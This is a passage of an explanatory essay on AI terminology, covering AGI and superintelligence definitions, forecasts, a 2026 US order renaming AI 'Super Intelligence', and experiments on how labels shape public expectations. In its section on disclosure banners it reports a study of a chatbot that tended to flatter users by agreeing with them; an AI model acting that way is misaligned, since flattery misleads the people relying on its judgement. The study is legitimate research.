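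Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he called AGI an imprecise term that had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. This is a far higher standard than Hendrycks's well-educated adult. But a reader who saw only the name in a headline could reasonably think it covered products already on sale.

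### Why forecasts of AGI differ by decades

A forecast of AGI is only as clear as the event it predicts, and forecasters have been asked about very different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, does well in school mathematics, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
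| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder Turing test, does well on exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The first two dates are from the forecasting website Metaculus, as of July 2026. The third, 2047, is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

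The first and last rows are more than twenty years apart partly because they come from different groups of forecasters, so the gap exaggerates the effect of the definition. The two Metaculus dates are a better comparison, because both come from users of the same site. They are about four years apart, and one likely reason is that the harder question requires a robot that can assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from its instructions, which takes more than skill with text.

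The word "every" makes the Institute's definition strict. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would still not qualify if the best tenth of psychotherapists did their work better. The Institute's median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts' median estimate was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Half of that implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, though combining two medians this way is only approximate.

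If a newspaper reports that "experts expect AGI in 2050" and "forecasters expect AGI in 2028", the two groups don't necessarily disagree about the technology. They may mean different things by "AGI", so one person could believe both forecasts.

### The contract that depended on AGI

"AGI" once had legal force in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning at least $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profits, but profits have little to do with generality. A company could earn that much from a narrow product with no competitors, or build a very general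 system and lose money on it.

The companies renegotiated twice. In October 2025 Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and any declaration of AGI would have gone to an independent panel. In April 2026 they dropped the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Exame adds that the panel is gone and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

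Under the April terms, none of these rights or payments depends on the word "AGI". This mattered a few months later, when OpenAI claimed, as Live Science reported, that the AGI era had begun. Under the old contract, that claim could have started an expensive argument. Fixed dates are a crude substitute for a definition, but both companies can easily tell when they have passed.

### What researchers mean by superintelligence

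The research idea of superintelligence goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

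The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard modern definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes chess programs, which greatly exceed humans in only one domain. It also excludes a system that is only slightly better than the average person at everything, although such a system would count as AGI on many definitions.

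Companies had begun to use the word "superintelligence" more freely before any government did. In June 2025 Altman called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". The next month Mark Zuckerberg, who had just set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Both men were describing a goal, but the word had started to appear in the names of companies and departments, where people could mistake it for a description of something that already existed.

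Many researchers and some politicians want to prevent superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban its development, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The word therefore already had a fairly precise meaning and frightening associations when the US government gave it a different meaning.

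### How the US government came to adopt the name

At an AI summit in Washington in July 2025, President Trump said that he didn't like the name "artificial" anything, asked for it to be changed, and called the technology "genius". In 2026 he asked for alternatives on social media. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* lists "supreme" and "superior" among the options he suggested.

Donald Trump chose "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new term at the Security Council the next day. On 29 September, Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House and then signed Executive Order 14434,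 "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text of the order. Trump credits American scientists with naming the field seventy years ago and argues that today's technology far exceeds what they envisioned. He says frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence, and that they help people to be creative and to do things that were previously impossible in science, medicine and other fields. He concludes that as these abilities improve, the systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence", and that the government's vocabulary should reflect this.

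Executive branch agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They need not change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Trump also made it policy that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting, but he did not explain how officials should respond to letters that use them.

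Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order (91 Fed. Reg. 63129), says very little changes immediately for most companies. The order puts no duties on private parties and contains no penalties. The firm still suggests that companies choose their words carefully in proposals and filings to agencies, and keep the old term when citing a statute or contract that uses it.

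### The old definition under the new name

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had. That definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and is in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*(3). It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. Such systems use inputs to perceive an environment, automatically analyse what they perceive to build models, and use the models to work out options.

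On a natural reading, an ordinary spam filter meets the whole definition of Super Intelligence. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It takes in emails, learns from them which words are common in spam, and uses what it learned to decide where a new message should go. Programs that recommend films or estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan also meet the definition.

Trump justified the new name by what frontier systems can do, but his order applies it to everything the statute covers. Even if GPT-6 Astra were superintelligent, that wouldn't justify using the word for a spam filter. The new name also departs from the usual ranking of terms. On DeepMind's scale, superintelligence is the highest level a general system can reach, but under the order a program doesn't have to be general to be called Super Intelligence.

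The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on the same day, avoids this difficulty by using the term "frontier models" to identify the companies it covers. Arnold & Porter quote its call for controls and audits at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". The maker of a spam filter is therefore not expected to set up an independent board committee.

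### The argument for the new name

One of the administration's two arguments is that "artificial" gives the wrong impression. This argument deserves more respect than it usually received, since Herbert Simon had the same worry decades earlier. Someone who thinks AI is a kind of trick may underestimate what it can do. But Simon's comparison of artificial and synthetic sapphires suggests a smaller change. "Synthetic intelligence" or "machine intelligence" would have removed the hint of fakery without claiming anything about how intelligent the systems are.

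The other argument is that the systems now do more than the old name describes. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, objects that "artificial intelligence" implies "simply imitating or automating human intelligence". But in 1955 McCarthy and his colleagues already hoped for machines that would use language, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. Current systems may be more capable than people expected by now, but they do not go far beyond what the field's founders imagined.

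"Artificial" describes where a thing came from, and "super" describes how good it is, so a system can be both. Researchers often write "artificial superintelligence" for this reason. The Trump administration dropped "artificial", the part of the name that showed a machine was involved. In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Because "intelligence" in Clayton's title means spying, a newcomer might easily think the new unit does that too.

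The White House has also been open about wanting a more attractive name. *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson, Liz Huston, saying the government should use one "that reflects the full promise and opportunities of this technology". Hindustan Times connects the change to public hostility, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. A government can properly promote an industry it supports, but a name chosen for the technology's promise is poor evidence that the systems deserve it, and it leaves out the risks that the same officials were discussing with the companies.

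### The argument against it

Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, objected that the term "exaggerates the current capacities of AI" and doubted that it would stick. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said developers have a strong incentive to call their products super, and considered the name "just marketing". The Week collected both comments from other outlets.

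The name "super intelligence" is premature for frontier models and false for most of the software the statute covers. Tom's Hardware judges that the latest models are nowhere near what experts mean by superintelligence, which is too dismissive of models that now outperform almost everyone at some mathematics and some computer security. Breadth is the harder requirement. Bostrom's definition requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually every domain, and the best agents still failed most of the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

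A more practical objection is that two very different things now have almost the same name. Capital letters and a space distinguish them in print, but not in speech. If a senator asked in a hearing whether an agency was using superintelligence to process benefit claims, an official could truthfully say yes because the agency had a program that sorts forms. Viewers who know the word from warnings about human extinction would take the answer to mean something else. The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar problem, since a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on everything the executive branch calls SI.

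The new name could even defeat its own purpose. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, quotes Trump's claim that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax, and comments that most Americans are worried because they already think AI is real. A more impressive name does nothing to reassure someone who is afraid of losing a job to it. Lawler also reports a YouGov poll from the week of the order in which 53 percent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, 9 percent preferred "super intelligence", and 38 percent chose neither. The poll measured first reactions to an unfamiliar phrase, so opinion could still change.

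### Which agencies and companies changed their wording

Agencies complied fairly quickly. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The abbreviation "SI" is awkward for NIST because it is also the official short name of the metric system, on which NIST is the American authority.

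On 23 October the Marine Corps told its personnel to write "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) notes that the guidance does not change the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use. The Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts to help lay out the systems inside a new attack submarine.

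The largest visible change came on 13 November, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and the web address si.mil. Cameron Stanley, who leads it, said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." But ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its existing programmes continue unchanged. In July, the department awarded an $821 million task order for one of them, a data platform. The order covers data operations, cybersecurity and a service desk, among other things. The new name no longer indicates that the office deals with digital systems in general.

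The White House's web page for the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) still used the older term "AI" in the site's menu, which included links labelled "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov".

Among company executives, Nvidia's Jensen Huang was the most enthusiastic about the term "super intelligence". He had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories", and when he said "AI" at the White House he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this." Elon Musk also corrected himself. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that when someone later asked on X whether SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, Musk answered, "Yes, we will make that change." Bloomberg was still writing "SpaceXAI" in late November.

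Other executives at the White House event kept saying "AI". Company representatives would not discuss the change on the record, but some told Lawler that they supported it and planned to say "SI" when dealing with the president and the federal government. Others did not expect it to spread beyond those settings. One person compared it with Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America, which many oil executives adopted. If companies do this, their use of "SI" in a statement may mainly reflect whom they were addressing.

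State governments don't have to adopt the federal wording. A firm that sells the same program to a federal agency and a state may have to call it SI in its federal documents and AI in its state ones. Mondaq warns that federal wording could also diverge from international standards and from companies' own compliance rules, which refer to AI.

The United States and China use different names for the AI talks announced after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The United States called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. But China's own statement, published a day later, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Chinese term for AI may have given Beijing less reason to change, since its first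 part, *réngōng*, is closer to "man-made", the meaning Simon had wanted from "artificial", than to "fake".

### Pressure on the press and the public

Trump's public statements soon went further than his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" "THE ENEMY", but mentioned no penalty. On 27 October he asked when The Wall Street Journal would adopt the new name and promised to ban the old one "in all relevant documents, and everything else".

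IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) points out that the order sets policy for the executive branch and does not prohibit companies, news organisations or the public from using the established term. A president cannot extend the order to them by posting about it. The White House can still apply pressure in other ways. In 2025 it barred Associated Press reporters from some events because the agency kept writing "Gulf of Mexico".

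Trump was still complaining about the Journal and Fox News at the end of November, so evidently neither had changed its usage. Other outlets generally reported the new name in quotation marks and kept writing "AI" themselves. This is sensible for now. Readers need to know what the government calls the technology, but a reporter who used "super intelligence" as an ordinary term would have no clear way to write about superintelligence in the older sense.

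On Saturday 28 November, Trump criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence". He added that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "super intelligence". The SEC regulates American financial markets and what public companies tell investors. Trump did not explain whom the rule would cover or how it would work. Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* reports that he gave no timetable and that the SEC had not commented.

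The reaction was mostly mockery, but Billy Binion, a reporter for Reason magazine, made a serious point. Critics have long accused progressives of policing language with expressions such as "birthing person", and he saw little difference between that and a president insisting on his own term. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes him and Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, who said he would disregard anyone who endorsed the phrase.

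The SEC has some ways to influence companies' wording without a binding rule. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains that one of the SEC's statutes lets it define terms and warn companies that a similar term might mislead investors. Its staff could also issue guidance, or review companies' filings and ask why they had not used the preferred name. A company that wants approval for a share offering may adopt the term to avoid an argument. To make the term binding, the agency would probably have to go through formal rulemaking and weigh the costs of the change against its benefits.

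It is hard to see how the SEC could claim that a new label would benefit investors. Investors would learn nothing from it about a company's products, particularly if it had the same legal meaning as the old one, and it might mislead them. In March 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. If it now required a lender to call routine credit-scoring software "super intelligence", it would be requiring a similar exaggeration.

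The First Amendment is a further obstacle, because it limits the government's power to make people say things. Agencies can require companies to disclose plain facts, such as their revenue. But in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014, and again in 2015, that the SEC could not make companies describe products as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a label concerning minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges objected to forcing companies to state a contested moral judgement about their own goods. "Super intelligence" is a judgement about quality rather than morality, so the case would not settle the matter, but it would help a company that sued. The SEC would struggle to present the name as an uncontroversial fact when most computer scientists use it for something that does not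 yet exist.

### The definition that was due in November

The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until that same Saturday, to send Trump proposed legislation defining "Super Intelligence". He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one for "artificial intelligence", and suggest changes to the statutes that use the old term. At the end of November it was unclear whether he had done so. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition.

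Whoever writes the definition will have to either keep the law's present coverage or narrow it to fit the name. Keeping the broad wording would leave existing programmes undisturbed, but spam filters would still count as Super Intelligence. Limiting the term to systems with the abilities Trump described would suit the name better, but Congress would then need a threshold for those abilities and another term for the ordinary software below it. The obvious candidate is "artificial intelligence", but the executive branch has promised not to acknowledge that term.

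## Do names change what people expect?

President Trump thought "artificial" made people underrate the technology, and critics of "Super Intelligence" think the new name will make people overrate it. Both assume that names change expectations, as do many critics of the name "artificial intelligence". In PC Gamer's *We need a better name for AI*, Jess Kinghorn writes that "AI" oversells current products by making people imagine machines that think, and that going back to "machine learning" might manage expectations. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* claims that describing systems in human terms encourages the public to believe that the systems' intelligence is comparable to ours, or that nobody can control them.

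Researchers can test such claims by giving similar groups of people different words for the same thing and comparing their answers.

### Experiments with labels

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, run mostly with people in Britain before ChatGPT existed. In the first, each of 397 participants saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", and learned nothing else about the system. They then rated the system on six properties, including how competent, complex and human-like it seemed.

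In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, a decision-maker assigns him a piece of factory machinery to check, and in the other, the decision-maker judges his call-centre work from recordings. The story referred to the decision-maker as a manager or by one of six technical terms. The table gives the average ratings for the six terms that appeared in both experiments.

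| Term | Competence (1–5) | Human-likeness (1–5) | Trust to judge Chris's work (1–7) | Trust to assign his work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 1.76 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 1.90 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |

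Labels clearly affected first impressions. The choice of term accounted for 18 percent of the variation in competence ratings and 14 percent in human-likeness ratings. "Algorithm" scored about half a standard deviation below "artificial intelligence" for competence. "Machine learning", which appeared only in the first experiment, scored 3.69, so Kinghorn's suggestion has some support. But a plain name does not always lower expectations. People rated a "computer program" slightly more competent than an "artificial intelligence", and a "computer" higher still, at 4.23.

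The effect disappeared when Langer and colleagues asked about particular tasks. Participants in the first experiment rated how well the system would do thirteen tasks compared with a human, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. No term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and none of the differences was statistically significant. By comparison, the ratings for predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness differed by about 1.8 points. The researchers suggest that comparing the system with a human may have led people to treat every term as "not a human". Still, these ratings are closer to what most people mean by expectations than a general impression of competence is.

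The second experiment gives no simple ranking of names either. Of the six terms, "sophisticated statistical model" earned the most trust for judging Chris's work and the least for assigning it. Trust depended more on the task than on the name. People's trust in an "artificial intelligence" was nearly two and a half points higher for assigning work than for judging it, while the largest gap between any two terms on the same task was about 1.2 points. Ratings of fairness also varied with the term, but scores on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just did not. Only 40 to 48 people saw each combination of term and task, so the exact order of the terms is uncertain.

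Participants considered "artificial intelligence" the most human-like of the ten terms, yet trusted it least of the six to judge an employee. Critics of human-like language often fear the opposite, that it makes people trust machines too much.

A label may matter more when people use it to judge what they can safely do. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers on five driver-assistance systems, identified by name but not by manufacturer. For "Autopilot", 48 percent thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 percent for any other name, including "Super Cruise", a Cadillac system designed for hands-free driving. Some drivers probably recognised "Autopilot" as Tesla's system and answered from what they had heard about it, so the name may not explain the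 whole difference. But this kind of misunderstanding could kill someone, which is unlikely with a half-point difference in perceived competence.

### Experiments with descriptions

Most people meet a name as part of a description, and several experiments vary the description rather than the name. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) used two short pitches for each of 16 invented products. One pitch described the product in human terms, with words such as "know", "choose" or "tell", and the other avoided such words. The 954 participants saw pairs of similar products, one described in each style, and chose the one they would trust more for their own use or the one they expected to give most users better results.

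On personal trust, people picked the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51 percent, which chance could easily produce. If the choices were independent, the result would be compatible with a true preference of about 49.6 to 52.4 percent. They were not quite independent, since each person made eight, but a large general effect is unlikely.

There were exceptions. People leaned towards the human-like description for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in the first of two rounds they leaned away from it for drones. When Inie and colleagues changed the type of human-like wording in the second round, people still leaned towards it for assistants but no longer leaned away from it for drones. With so many comparisons, some exceptions would turn up by chance. The overall null result is more believable because one of the four researchers, Emily Bender,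 has long argued against human-like descriptions and had no obvious reason to want that result.

Two years later, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured a larger set of outcomes and got much the same result. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of edited articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the text about language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group's answers changed.

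Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be if the wording had an effect with how likely they would be if it had none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, which Brookings thinks such language encourages. The result for the other outcome, whether AI would equal human teachers, was inconclusive.

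Another group of participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing. The experiment could therefore detect a change of opinion within a single session. But the sample of 815 was too small to rule out slight effects of wording, and for language models alone, five of the 13 outcomes were inconclusive.

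Videos with a stronger message had more effect on how people imagined the systems. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos lasted under five minutes and shared much of their content. Afterwards, participants rated how far the models had 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the others. The companion video raised ratings of mental and emotional capacities but not of bodily ones such as feeling tired.

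Crediting a model with more of a mind did not mean trusting it more. People who watched the companion video rated their trust in a model's outputs at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues replicated the main finding with 604 new participants and measured whether people accepted a model's answers to factual questions. The machine video made people less likely to accept answers that contradicted themselves, such as one saying that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

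These results probably differ from Hou's because of what the texts and videos claimed. Hou's group changed the style of an article but not its substance, while the companion video argued that language models could be genuine social partners. People seem to respond more to a claim about what a system is than to a human-sounding verb. On this evidence, a new name will matter most if its audience takes it as a claim about what the system is.

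Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to have very little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A banner that identified the chatbot as AI made no significant difference to how they rated it, perhaps because most had already guessed. A banner that warned of its flattery lowered their trust in its moral judgement by 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reduce its influence on them.

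### What one session cannot show about years of exposure

Everyone in these experiments had heard about thinking machines before taking part. Bender's encyclopedia article traces the idea through fiction, including Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", and Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s. Random assignment spreads such influences evenly between the groups, so an experiment can isolate the effect of one more exposure to a word, but it cannot measure the effect of the thousands that came before.

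A single session also doesn't show how long an effect lasts. A difference of a third of a point might vanish by the next morning, or it might grow as friends and newspapers repeat the same word. The experiments don't test some of the other effects a name could have, such as influencing which companies a journalist groups together or which legislative committee takes up a bill.

Repeated surveys can track beliefs over longer periods. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about a thousand Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept 11,790 answers, which ranged from a calculator to "a fairy godmother". They scored human-likeness by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" fitted a sentence better than "it". For "AI is a teacher", the model gave a higher probability to "He is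 a teacher" than to "It is a teacher", so the metaphor counted as human-like.

The share of Americans' metaphors for AI that were human-like rose by 34 percent over the period, and the metaphors became 41 percent warmer. Comparisons with a friend, a teacher or an assistant became more common, while those with a computer or a search engine became rarer. The average competence that the metaphors implied fell by 8 percent.

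The survey asked about "AI" throughout, so a change of name cannot explain the trend. The systems, people's experience of them and the news coverage all changed, and the survey cannot separate their effects. The respondents also differed from month to month, though Cheng and colleagues matched each sample to the population. Metaphors helped predict who trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 percent. But people may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it.

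People may learn more about a chatbot from using it than from its name. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had 115 people hold more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth, competence and an apparent understanding of the user's point of view all predicted trust. If people form their expectations this way, a name should matter most to those who have not yet tried the system or cannot, such as loan applicants whose bank uses it to assess their applications.

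### Wishful mnemonics

Researchers know the systems far better than the public does, but they also choose most of the names. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott complained about the harm researchers could do to themselves through the names they chose. Programmers use mnemonics, names that help people remember what a piece of code is for. McDermott called some of them "wishful" because they described what the programmer hoped the code would do.

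McDermott's example was a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The program would run the same way under any other name, but a person who reads in the code that it calls UNDERSTAND on a sentence may conclude that it understands the sentence. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott wrote that the researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He recommended calling the loop G0034, a meaningless label of the kind that the programming language Lisp generates automatically, and then seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implemented some part of understanding.

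McDermott's larger example was the General Problem Solver, which Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote in the 1950s. The program compared the current state of a puzzle with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. He thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied his point to the names of tests. One of her examples was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which a system answers a question about a Wikipedia passage by picking out a stretch of the text. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba slightly exceeded the human score, and news reports said that computers could now read better than people. But reading also involves drawing conclusions that the text doesn't state and noticing when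 it doesn't answer a question, and the test required neither.

Researchers already had evidence that these systems were fragile. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 of them by adding an irrelevant sentence to each passage, and the average score fell from 75 to 36 percent. One question asked which quarterback had been 38 years old at a certain Super Bowl, and the passage said it was John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and a different, invented game, a system answered "Jeff Dean". Such failures would have surprised anyone who took the phrase "question answering" at face value.

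### Underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, a specialist in language processing at New York University, used the same experiment to make the opposite complaint. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), he pointed out that researchers were still citing Jia and Liang's 2017 result as evidence about current systems, although the experiment had included none of the large pretrained models that had since become standard. Some of those models handled the added sentences much better, so the result no longer accurately described the systems of 2021.

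Bowman thought that many of his colleagues meant well when they underclaimed, because they wanted to counter hype. But he argued that experts who insist a system does not work lose credibility with people who can see it working, and are then less likely to be heard when they warn that it is biased. He also argued that underclaiming leaves society less prepared for much more capable systems.

McDermott's test applies to dismissive names too. A researcher who named the same loop JUST_PREDICT would also be begging the question, as does anyone who treats the phrase "stochastic parrot" as proof that a model cannot reason. The name G0034 supports neither view, so people have to look at what the program does. McDermott also considered the programmer guilty only "until proven innocent", which allows that the name UNDERSTAND might one day be accurate.

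Many current terms are harder to replace than the name of a loop, because they have a technical meaning that specialists need. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue in a 2026 paper that terms such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent" have both a narrow technical definition and a broader human one. The paper's abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). An engineer can use "hallucination" to mean only that a model has produced a false statement, while the word can suggest to someone else that the model perceives things.

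In *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Bender and Nanna Inie ask scientists, journalists and everyone else to rephrase such language deliberately, though they admit this may feel awkward at first. Their own experiment found no general effect on trust, but it tested members of the public choosing between imaginary products. McDermott worried about specialists who work with a misleading name for years, and none of these experiments tested them. An accurate description is still worth preferring even if an inaccurate one does no measurable harm.

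### Predictions that failed in both directions

Simon and Newell preferred the modest name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", but they still made an overly optimistic prediction. In a talk that Simon gave in November 1957, published the next year, they predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue's victory came thirty years after their deadline. Their case is some evidence against the idea that grand names cause overclaiming, because if they did, people who preferred modest names should have made more sober predictions.

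Geoffrey Hinton also made a bold prediction without using a grand name for the technology. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he immediately added that it might take ten. Five years later, programs could match specialists at finding certain abnormalities in certain kinds of scan, but hospitals still needed radiologists for the rest of the job. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record number of places, and Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing, though not the direction. He seems to have generalised from deep learning's success in recognising images to a whole occupation.

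At Tesla, a grand name and a grand prediction did go together. The company had been selling an option called "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and in April 2019 Elon Musk said that "next year for sure" it would have more than a million robotaxis on the road. At the end of 2020 it had none. When Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in each car to monitor it. Both the name and the prediction could help Tesla sell cars, so the fact that they occurred together does not show that one caused the other.

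Sceptics have made equally large mistakes. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns. They wanted questions that no obvious statistical test on a collection of text could reliably answer. One asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". In the strongest form of their argument, the three researchers claimed that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense in which people think.

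By 2019, language models fine-tuned on similar questions were scoring over 90 percent. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later paper that Davis and Morgenstern helped to write, accepted that the models had beaten the test but denied that they had acquired common sense. Someone can hold that view consistently only by giving up the strong claim of 2012, because if answering the questions required thinking, then models that had learned statistically from text were thinking.

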